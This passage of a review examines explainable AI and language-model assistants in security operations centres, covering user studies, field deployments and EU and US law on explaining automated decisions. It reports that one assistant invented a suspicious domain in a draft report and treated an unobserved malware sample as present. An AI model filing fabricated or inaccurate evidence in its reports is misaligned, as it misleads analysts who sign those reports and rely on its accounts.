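The counterfactual display sometimes had sliders that let people change a detail of the alert and see whether the AI's decision changed. The display took the most time and effort to use, but people made more correct decisions with it than with a written reason. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons without questioning them.

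Every participant got an explanation on every alert, so the experiment can't show that any style is better than a verdict alone. The paper calls its trust scores "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system. It also calls the decision changes under the last style "justified", although it counted every change, for better or worse. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design guidelines as preliminary because of the small sample.

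Four alerts per style are also too few to show how people behave once they are used to a tool. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) followed participants through a longer sequence of alerts in a simulated SOC. Some accepted more of the AI's recommendations and decided faster as they went on. Others, who saw a misleading recommendation early, kept checking and overriding the AI even after it improved. Participants were also more likely to accept assertively worded recommendations, regardless of the alert's quality.

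This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet compares people who encountered an early error with people who didn't. If early errors do have lasting effects, analysts in a SOC that introduces a tool during a bad week could ignore it for months. Bono tried to avoid such effects by telling the aware group the agent's accuracy in advance.

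### People and models use different evidence

Explanations may be hard to use partly because models rely on different information from analysts. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) had 38 experts and 72 novices play an online game in which they classified 20 Windows programs as malicious or benign. Players started with an empty report on each program and spent points to reveal information, such as its network traffic or digital signature, which let the researchers record what they chose to look at.

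Experts classified 16.1 programs correctly on average and novices 13.7. Two models trained on 21,944 reports did about as well as the experts, with 17 for a random forest and 16 for a neural network. Experts looked most often at what a program did when it ran: its network traffic, the processes it started and the files it changed. They checked the program's resources, which include its icons and menus, least often, but SHAP values showed that both models relied on these most.

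The models' use of resources was partly justified, because malware often hides other programs there. Yet 96% of the experts who correctly classified one such file never looked at its resources. A faithful explanation of either model would therefore direct experts to real evidence that they don't normally need, and they would have to learn how to interpret it before deciding whether the model was right.

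The game also tested how people react to other tools' mistakes. Five antivirus products had flagged a harmless program that shows how a disk is being used, and 41 of the 61 novices who looked at these results wrongly called it malicious. The researchers also edited the results for a piece of spyware so that no product had flagged it, and only 12 of 61 novices called it benign. Experts made five mistakes out of 28 on the first program and none on the second.

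False alarms therefore misled people more than false reassurance did, the reverse of the pattern in Microsoft's trial. This is possibly because analysts know antivirus products often miss new malware, so they learn little from the lack of a detection. By contrast, Bono had told his analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. The two programs in the game may also have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group saw them with correct antivirus results.

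### Whether checking costs less than redoing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people over-rely on AI when checking it isn't worth the effort. An explanation gives them no new reason to check if checking it takes about as much work as doing the task alone. If an analyst needs ten minutes to investigate the accounts laptop, a link to a search showing that no other machine has contacted the server might reduce part of that work to a minute. A SHAP value of +0.30 for the server would not shorten the investigation.

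In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, adding explanations reduced over-reliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones. In the harder mazes, the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned more money. In the last experiment, they valued explanations more when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

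Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can confirm a route by following it, whereas an alert explanation can pass every check and still omit something important.

The security experiments mostly fit the hypothesis, although none was designed to test it. In Sandia's spam task, people took only 3.8 seconds to answer correctly without an explanation, so reading seven features could hardly save time. The largest table added about 0.4 seconds, which suggests many people barely read it. However, the hypothesis doesn't explain why explanations made people worse at noticing missed spam.

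In the Microsoft trial, analysts could read the agent's reason in seconds, but to check it they had to open the email and its attachments, as the control group did. For example, one sample reason was that the sender's address and branding were consistent with a professional newsletter, which an analyst could verify only by examining them.

The trial also allows a more precise test. Checking a verdict is worthwhile if

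chance that the verdict is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. By the accuracy figures given to the aware group, accepting a "not malicious" verdict unchecked would lose 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points on average, and accepting a "malicious" verdict unchecked would lose 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 points. The incentive to check was therefore the same for both, if checks were equally difficult and equally likely to reveal a mistake. Yet seeing the agent's verdict clearly increased agreement only when the verdict was "not malicious". Perhaps analysts are used to examining anything flagged as malicious, or find it harder to prove that an email is harmless. Aonzo and colleagues' experts also looked at more information when a program was benign.

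Two experiments found clear benefits from help that seems easy to use. *Explain, Don’t Just Warn!* (2025) compared ordinary phishing warnings with warnings that pointed out suspicious features of a web page. Of the 150 participants, those who knew little about security benefited most. Participants who had seen the explained warnings were better at identifying phishing even when no warning appeared, so they had probably learned what to look for. An experienced analyst would have less to gain from this learning, which is different from making a single verdict easier to check.

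*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects information relevant to a network alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending a verdict. Thirteen people without SOC experience classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and in 24% less time with the assistant. This supports the idea that explanations should reduce the work of finding evidence. But the assistant also changed which data people saw, so the benefit may have come from the selection rather than the explanations.

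Rajhans's counterfactuals are the main evidence against the rule that explanations are better when they take less effort to check. They took more effort than written reasons, but people who used them made more correct decisions. Being easy to check is not enough if the check can't expose a mistake. An analyst who moves a slider can discover that the AI would give the same verdict without the supposedly decisive detail, which rereading a fluent paragraph may not reveal.

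Forcing people to check an AI's recommendations has drawbacks too. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research in which people had to wait before seeing an AI's explanation. These people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, and did no better overall than people working without AI.

Testing the hypothesis properly would require timing analysts both when they investigate alerts unaided and when they check explanations, while varying the difficulty of the alerts and the effort of checking. Analysts should have access to the suspicious file or email throughout, as they usually do at work. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021) points out that an analyst may find it quicker to inspect the file than to work out why one of several detectors flagged it.

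## Observations of learned tools inside working security teams

Participants in an experiment see whatever explanation the researcher gives them, but analysts at work can ignore explanations. When researchers from Sandia gave a working incident-response team SHAP explanations, the analysts rarely opened them. Analysts at a university SOC later used an AI assistant on nearly half of their tickets. Its explanations can't account for all of that use, because the assistant also did much of the analysts' routine work.

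### Feature attributions that few analysts opened

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), studied 11 analysts who took turns handling incidents. A classifier labelled PDFs and macros as malicious, benign or uncertain. The analysts could already open an explanation of these labels, but it was poorly organised. The researchers introduced a bar chart of the ten most influential features, with red bars for signs of malware and green bars for signs of a harmless file. To avoid interrupting anyone, they had the software record clicks for 36 days before the change and 43 days after.

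The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation for two of nine promoted alerts and the new chart for two of eight. The published analysis covers only these 17, so it doesn't show whether analysts used the chart to dismiss any of the others.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the chart did not improve analysts' accuracy, but their data show only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not who was right. Analysts opened an explanation for only four of the promoted alerts. They agreed with the classifier on three, and the classifier was uncertain about the fourth. The evidence on trust is weaker still, because only one of the 11 analysts answered the questionnaire. Nyre-Yu and colleagues wrote in the summary of their 2021 report that the explanations increased trust, but in the 2022 paper they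 say only that the explanations were intended to do so.

The chart was easy to miss because it was in a folding menu in the file-scanning program. Analysts made their decisions in a separate incident tracker, which already displayed the classifier's verdict. Some analysts said they did not use the chart because they had missed the one-day training.

A better location might not have been enough. The researchers concluded that they had wrongly assumed understanding the classifier's reasons would help with triage. The team had several detectors, which often disagreed about difficult files, and the analysts' job did not include checking the reasoning of any one of them. Following the same manual steps for every alert may also have helped analysts judge consistently.

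The people who maintained the classifier were more interested. They looked for its mistakes, worked out what the files really were, and added useful examples to the training data. In interviews, all three said the chart should show how confident the classifier was. They also said that ten features might account for only a small part of the score, and that analysts might not understand names such as "pdf text keyword view". The chart also didn't link a feature to the part of the file that produced its value.

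The interviews showed that the main maintainer trusted analysts' verdicts more than the classifier's, but that analysts tended to agree with the classifier. If their verdicts become training labels, the classifier could relearn its own mistakes.

### Scores that analysts misread

Analysts may also want to use a tool they misunderstand. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts try two tools for 75 minutes each. The analysts worked in real SOCs, but the test took place on an isolated practice network. The researchers staged the attacks, so they knew which activity was malicious.

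One tool, a commercial malware detector, scored files from 1 to 10 and gave a confidence level for each score. The confidence was always 100%, which made one analyst suspicious: "Why trust this score?" The other tool, Situ, gave network traffic an anomaly score. The researchers had explained this score beforehand, but only one analyst later claimed to understand how Situ calculated it. Some analysts didn't distinguish between anomalous and malicious traffic, and one dismissed high-scoring events that involved little data transfer.

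When analysts used Situ, an average of 57% of the attacks they thought they had found were harmless, compared with 28% for the malware detector. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the malware detector labelled files outright, while Situ left analysts to decide whether unusual traffic was an attack. But every comment was positive when the researchers asked whether analysts would use Situ at work, which suggests that enthusiasm for a tool is poor evidence that people interpret it correctly.

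### An assistant that gathers the evidence

Two PhD students worked as tier-1 analysts in a large university's SOC during 14 months of fieldwork for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). They used what they learned to build an assistant around a language model. An analyst gives it a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert. The assistant searches the logs, checks outside addresses against reputation services, and identifies the device and its owner. It then drafts a closing report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. The assistant can read data from the SOC's systems but can't change anything in them, and the analyst decides what to file.

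During the last four months, other analysts could use the assistant only if the SOC's managers considered them experienced. Six used it, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports these analysts filed on 108 tickets. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets.

At first, the analysts hardly used the assistant. They normally attached a screenshot of each lookup to their reports, but the assistant described the results in text, which they were unwilling to accept even when it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which defeated the purpose of automating them. In late May, the researchers made the assistant open the web page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have fabricated the screenshot.

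Use of the assistant then grew from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The median similarity between the assistant's drafts and the filed reports also rose, from 50% to 96.7%, but the first figure comes from only three tickets. The 50% figure also overstates how much text analysts reused. Two reports on the same event share addresses and names, so even a report an analyst wrote from scratch scores about 50%.

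The growth in use is better evidence that screenshots mattered, but it could have other causes. Analysts had more time to get used to the assistant, and in July the researchers added a new report layout based on the analysts' feedback. The screenshots also saved analysts from taking their own. Analysts kept at least some of them on 95 of the 105 later tickets, but that doesn't show that anyone examined them.

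It is plausible that analysts will use an assistant regularly only if they can check its work quickly. They sign the report, so they are responsible for any mistake in it. If checking a sentence means repeating the lookup, the assistant saves them no time. One analyst said they would need to see how the assistant had reached its conclusion to trust it more. The assistant kept a record of every search and result, but a screenshot is easier to check.

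Analysts could also rewrite the assistant's instructions, for example to change the order of its searches or the layout of its reports. Drafts that used an analyst's own instructions had a median similarity of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% for drafts that used the original instructions. The difference may partly reflect who wrote instructions and when, since keen users were probably more likely to write their own.

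### Keeping the evidence but changing the verdict

Analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). On the other 34 tickets, they replaced the recommendation with "no action" but usually kept most of the report, so they were evidently willing to accept the assistant's evidence even when they rejected its judgement.

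The full comparison, which follows from the published counts, shows that this independence went mostly in one direction:

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" | Recommendation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts accepted every benign verdict, and those drafts recommended no action that analysts could have removed. On the other 70 tickets, they kept both the assistant's verdict and its recommendation only about half the time. They changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of those less severe.

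This may be right for a SOC where most alerts are harmless. But the analysts corrected only apparent false alarms, never a benign verdict. Either the assistant cleared no real attacks or nobody noticed them. Bono's randomised phishing trial gives some reason for concern, because analysts there missed nearly half of the planted attacks that the agent had cleared. At the university, nobody independently investigated the tickets. Even if someone rechecked all 38 benign verdicts and found no attacks, the true share of attacks among such verdicts could be as high as about 8%.

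Many of the changed verdicts depended on local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same alert about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels to control infected machines, but students also use them for their own projects. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no record of how common such projects were. Banstola and colleagues therefore attribute its uncertainty to missing information rather than poor reasoning.

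An analyst could add this information to the assistant's instructions, but the assistant might then clear a tunnel set up by an attacker. Analysts could make the same mistake. Student projects are a good explanation for most of the 15 alerts, but the study doesn't establish that all of them were harmless.

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. This makes sense if they knew something that settled the question. But unless they recorded it, a colleague who reads the report later can't tell whether the case was straightforward or required judgement.

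### Seven conflicts and an invented domain

On seven tickets, the assistant's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the assistant. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a legitimate service that tells users their public IP address. Some data-stealing malware uses such services, so the alert linked to a page about one malware sample as background. The assistant's report treated that sample as present on the computer, although the assistant had found no matching activity there. A genuine screenshot of the malware page would have supported the wrong conclusion.

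The other six were judgement calls, five of them about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when its traffic matched an attack pattern. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw no reason to pursue it. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since a blocked attack does no harm even though its intent is malicious. Yang and colleagues' count of "real" alerts at the supercomputing centre depended on the same distinction.

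The assistant also invented evidence once. Its draft about a tunnel alert named a suspicious domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The name looked plausible because it fitted the pattern described in the alert, and the analyst learned that it was invented only by asking where it had come from.

Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. They compared the records of all 108 tickets and found no other invented evidence, so such inventions were probably rare. But one catch is weak evidence of vigilance in general, and analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, though they could have checked reports without sending one. A program that runs grounding tests could have caught the invented domain by searching for it in the alert and the results. It might have missed the malware error, because the link to the sample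 was in the alert.

### Asking for an interpretation instead of a verdict

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what analysts ask a language model that doesn't investigate alerts itself. The study collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4, now an old model, between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically what a command did. Another 22% were about writing or editing text, and 11% were about code. Most conversations with more than one query had only two or three queries.

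Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts want help understanding the evidence but prefer to decide for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, draws the same conclusion.

Other explanations are possible. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the information for a sound verdict. Analysts may also have received verdicts without asking for them, because answers about what a command did often pointed out suspicious behaviour. The researchers systematically classified the questions but not the answers, and they did not measure whether analysts' decisions became faster or more accurate.

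Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while the researchers classed 34 of the 45 analysts as low users. The number of people using the tool each month rose from 4 to 25, but 13 analysts stopped within two months. Three of them stopped after an apparent failure, such as a wrong answer or a refusal. Most of the others gave no sign of frustration, so the researchers can't tell from the logs why they stopped. CSIRO plans a follow-up that combines two years of data with analysts' own accounts, which could help explain who keeps using the tool and why.

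### Faster work

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, studied many more organisations but in less detail. They used records from 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, a language-model assistant that summarises incidents and suggests responses, and compared them with 88 similar organisations that had not. The records covered 95,522 incidents.

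The researchers compared how resolution times changed among Copilot adopters and non-adopters. They estimated that, from the third month after adoption, Copilot reduced adopters' times by 30% compared with what they would have been if they had changed by the same percentage as non-adopters' times. This estimate just reached statistical significance, and its standard error is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The researchers found no significant change in the first two months.

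This delay could mean that teams needed time to learn the tool. But Bono and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge that an organisation might buy Copilot when its security budget grows and then also hire more analysts. Organisations that expect the most benefit are also the most likely to buy it. The main analysis also included only adopters that had used Copilot at least 200 times, so it left out those that tried it briefly and gave up.

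The study measured only how quickly analysts resolved incidents, so an analyst who dismissed a real attack in two minutes would improve the average. The main analysis also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours, which may include some of the most serious ones.

The university study has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time, but nobody timed the analysts without it. The researchers compared the recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of manual work:

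| Analyst | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of ticket |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The recorded times include interruptions, so they may understate the savings. But analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and they may have chosen easier ones. A2 valued the assistant partly because it left more time for analysis, but also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." If an analyst depends on the assistant that much, an undetected weakness in it could affect most of their work.

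### Why one tool failed and another caught on

The tools at Sandia and the university differed in several ways:

| | Sandia's chart | The university's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it explained | Which features influenced a verdict | What the logs and other sources showed about the event |
| Work it replaced | None | Most of the lookups and much of the report |
| Where analysts found it | A menu in the file-scanning program | A separate web page |
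| Who could use it | The whole team | Experienced analysts who chose to |
| Support | One day of training | Researchers who worked in the team and kept revising the tool |

The difference is most likely because the assistant saved analysts work by producing a report they would otherwise have had to write, whereas Sandia's chart added to their reading. Location probably mattered less than it first appears, since the university's analysts also had to leave the ticketing system to use the assistant.

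*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* allows a useful comparison within one team, which first disliked a tool and later used it. Two researchers spent six months with the SOC of a multinational company and built several language-model tools. One of the tools turned plain-language requests into database searches. At first it relied mostly on a vendor's examples and could not read an alert's details, so it filled its searches with generic or invented values. Analysts found it disrupted their work.

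In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, researchers gave a tool a box where analysts could paste log entries, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples of their own searches. The paper reports that analysts then used the tool more often and found it much less disruptive. It attributes the growing acceptance of its tools partly to output that was easier to interpret, so convenience may not be the only reason. However, it gives no usage figures, and the director's involvement may have encouraged analysts to try the tool again.

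These analysts also treated the output as provisional. Before relying on it, they considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar requests gave consistent results, and whether checking it took more effort than it saved. But one new recruit began investigations with a tool that drafts an account of an incident's cause. This could help a beginner get started, or it could commit them to an explanation before they had looked at the evidence.

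The choice of users makes the later tools look more popular than they might be across an entire SOC. The university's managers chose experienced analysts, and those analysts chose the tickets. At eSentire, everyone in the study had volunteered, and most still used the model only occasionally. Sandia's figures, by contrast, cover a whole team on rotation, including people who had missed the training.

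The university's results are therefore weak evidence for explanation methods such as SHAP. They suggest that analysts value evidence about an event when it is easy to check and saves them work. To separate these effects, a SOC could randomly choose which tickets get the assistant and whether each draft shows its evidence as text or screenshots. Investigators who had seen neither the draft nor the analyst's verdict would then recheck a sample, including alerts that both the assistant and the analyst had called benign.

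Banstola and colleagues considered controlled experiments infeasible because they wanted to disrupt the analysts as little as possible. Randomising tickets need not disrupt them much, since the software could do it when an analyst opens one. Rechecking the analysts' verdicts would take the most work. If one benign verdict in 100 hid an attack, investigators would have to recheck about 300 benign verdicts to have a 95% chance of finding a missed attack.

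## What law, forensics and appeals require of an explanation

A company that suspends an employee's account or blocks a program may have to justify the decision to people outside the security team. In the EU, individuals can already demand an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 and probably won't cover ordinary malware detectors. US federal courts apply general rules of evidence to detectors' results, because a committee has put off a rule written for AI. A ranked list of features would rarely be enough for any of these purposes.

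### Why a feature ranking is not a reason

Suppose the company that owns the accounts laptop automatically suspends any account whose activity scores above 0.90. The model produced the laptop's score of 0.93, but people chose the threshold and decided to let the system suspend accounts before anyone checked. SHAP values explain only the score, not the company's rule or the facts that might justify applying it, and the employee may want to challenge either.

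A SHAP value is an average, so the employee can't rely on it to work out what the same script would have scored in the daytime. Subtracting the 0.05 that the hour added gives 0.88, which would have left the account open, but if the company reran the detector with the time changed to 14:00, the score might be 0.91.

A ranking is little better for an auditor or a judge, because it doesn't show how often the detector is wrong or whether anyone reviewed the result.

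| Reader | Main question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | What did the company rely on, and how can I dispute it? | The data, the rule, what would have changed the result, and a contact who can reverse it |
| Auditor | Does the system work as its operator claims, and can staff overrule it? | Logs, error rates and records of overrides |
| Court | Is the result reliable enough to support a finding? | Preserved evidence, tests in similar conditions and a witness who can answer questions |

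### The affected person's rights

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

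A ten-minute lockout probably isn't significant enough to fall under Article 22, but a suspension that costs a week's pay probably is. An employer can't necessarily avoid the article by having somebody click "approve". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it. An employer that suspends staff whenever a vendor's tool gives a high score may be in a similar position, though the ruling concerned credit.

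The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the leading ruling on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges that produced each value.

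The CJEU focused on whether she could understand the decision well enough to contest it. It held that the credit company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly. A complex formula alone would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. However, the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

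For a security tool, the words "actually applied" imply that an explanation must be faithful to the detector. An easy-to-read surrogate tree could fall short if it relies on different features from the detector. A faithful list of 135 weights could also fall short if the employee can't understand it.

The ruling also deals with explanations that don't match the decision. According to the Austrian court, the credit company had told the customer that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy. The CJEU held that, if this was so, the company must explain the difference. A SOC could face the same problem if it updated its detector after blocking an account and then used the new version to explain the block.

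The GDPR protects individuals and their personal data, so it doesn't help a software company whose installer an antivirus program has flagged. The EU's Digital Services Act may help if the dispute is with a service that hosts the company's content. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes content or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms must usually send the customer a statement of reasons. It has to include:

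- the facts the service relied on
- whether it used automated means to detect the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that it applied
- how the customer can challenge the decision.

The statement must be specific enough for the customer to challenge the decision effectively. "Our systems detected malware" would probably fail, but a service could comply without describing its model. Article 20 also requires online platforms, except small ones, to give customers at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. Under Article 21, the customer can take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision isn't binding.

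These rights depend on who did the blocking. A developer can use both Article 17 and Article 20 against a large app store. A web host that suspends a site must give the owner reasons, but it may not need a complaints system, because an ordinary web host may not count as an online platform. If a browser or antivirus program blocks the site, the Act probably gives its owner neither right, because the vendor doesn't host the site. Many antivirus vendors accept reports of false positives, but they largely decide for themselves how much to explain.

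### Auditors and the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can log events automatically, which produces the kinds of records an auditor needs. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system interpret and override its output and stay aware of automation bias.

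Most security detectors probably fall outside these duties. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also supports this reading, because its recitals limit safety components to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

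Tools that monitor staff are more likely to count as high-risk, because Annex III also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A program that ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data is therefore more likely to qualify than a malware scanner, which only examines files. The classification depends on the supplier's stated purpose, but a company that buys an ordinary network monitor and repurposes it to assess staff may take on the supplier's duties.

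The July amendment also postponed the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2027 date covers Annex III.

Even then, the rules may not cover older systems. The amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generally applies them to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors often retrain detectors, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a significant design change.

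Article 86 of the Act gives someone the right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions in which a human took part. It excludes critical-infrastructure systems and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

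It is debatable whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendment didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains it, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. That suggests Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Until a court settles the question, a suspended employee has a stronger case under the GDPR, which also already lets data-protection authorities demand any information they need for their work.

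### Detector verdicts as evidence in court

A court often won't need the detector's verdict. If investigators have the malicious file and the server's logs, the alert was only a lead. The verdict matters more if, for example, an employer has lost the file and has only the score to justify a dismissal.

In US federal courts, expert testimony that relies on a detector must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert has to show that the testimony will probably help the court and that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges commonly consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether specialists accept it.

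The law is less clear when no expert testifies, as when a technician prints out a score without knowing how the system works. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a certificate, but the certificate establishes only that the output is what the party says it is, not that it is correct. Rule 901(b)(9), another way to authenticate computer output, requires evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

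A federal advisory committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that covers only AI and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft would also require reasonable notice to the other side.

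The draft's commentary gives judges several things to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system
- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works.

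The commentary advises judges that they should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain how it reaches its results. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system learned and showing that it has a low error rate. A black-box detector with good test results might therefore be admissible, but a detailed SHAP chart probably would not make up for a lack of test results.

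A court told that a detector has a low error rate would have to ask which rate is meant. The detector in the earlier base-rate example wrongly flags only 0.1% of benign events, yet 91% of its alerts are false. A party could truthfully cite the first figure and leave a jury thinking that the detector's alerts are almost never wrong. The court also needs the second figure, measured on a network like the one in the case.

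A new rule is unlikely soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts in autumn 2026, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Opponents consider the rule unnecessary. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the US Justice Department as saying the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called it redundant. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without expert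 testimony, especially in criminal cases.

Another proposal would treat AI output as hearsay, applying the rule that generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that this would close the gap without excluding all such output. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and a lawyer can't cross-examine a program.

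Ontario, Canada, has been drafting rules on AI evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). A UK judge has told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

### When a vendor calls a program a threat

A security vendor can be sued over how it labels a program. Malwarebytes, which sells anti-malware software, labelled programs from its competitor Enigma "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". US law protects companies that filter objectionable material, but in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons.

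The case returned to the Ninth Circuit over whether the labels could count as false advertising. In June 2023 the court held that "malicious" and "threat", coming from a computer security company, were closer to statements of fact than to opinions. A competitor can therefore sue over them if it can prove they are false and meet the law's other requirements. The court did not allow a claim over "potentially unwanted program", as Tushnet (2023) explains in *The fact/opinion divide*. It was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so it did not find that Malwarebytes had mislabelled anything.

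The dissenting judge warned that the decision sent "a chilling message" to security companies, as Eslinger (2023) reported in *9th Circ. Revives Lanham Act Suit As Dissent Raises Red Flag*. Goldman, in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, also thought the ruling was bad for security and expected Enigma to lose eventually. Their concern is reasonable, because a vendor that fears lawsuits may hesitate to flag harmful software, which would leave its customers less protected.

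An explanation of the detector's score may not support the vendor's label. SHAP values could show that a program scored 0.93 because of how its developer compressed it, but a court would want to know whether the program harms computers. The vendor would need evidence of what the program does, or it could make a narrower claim, such as "our detector found this file similar to known malware".

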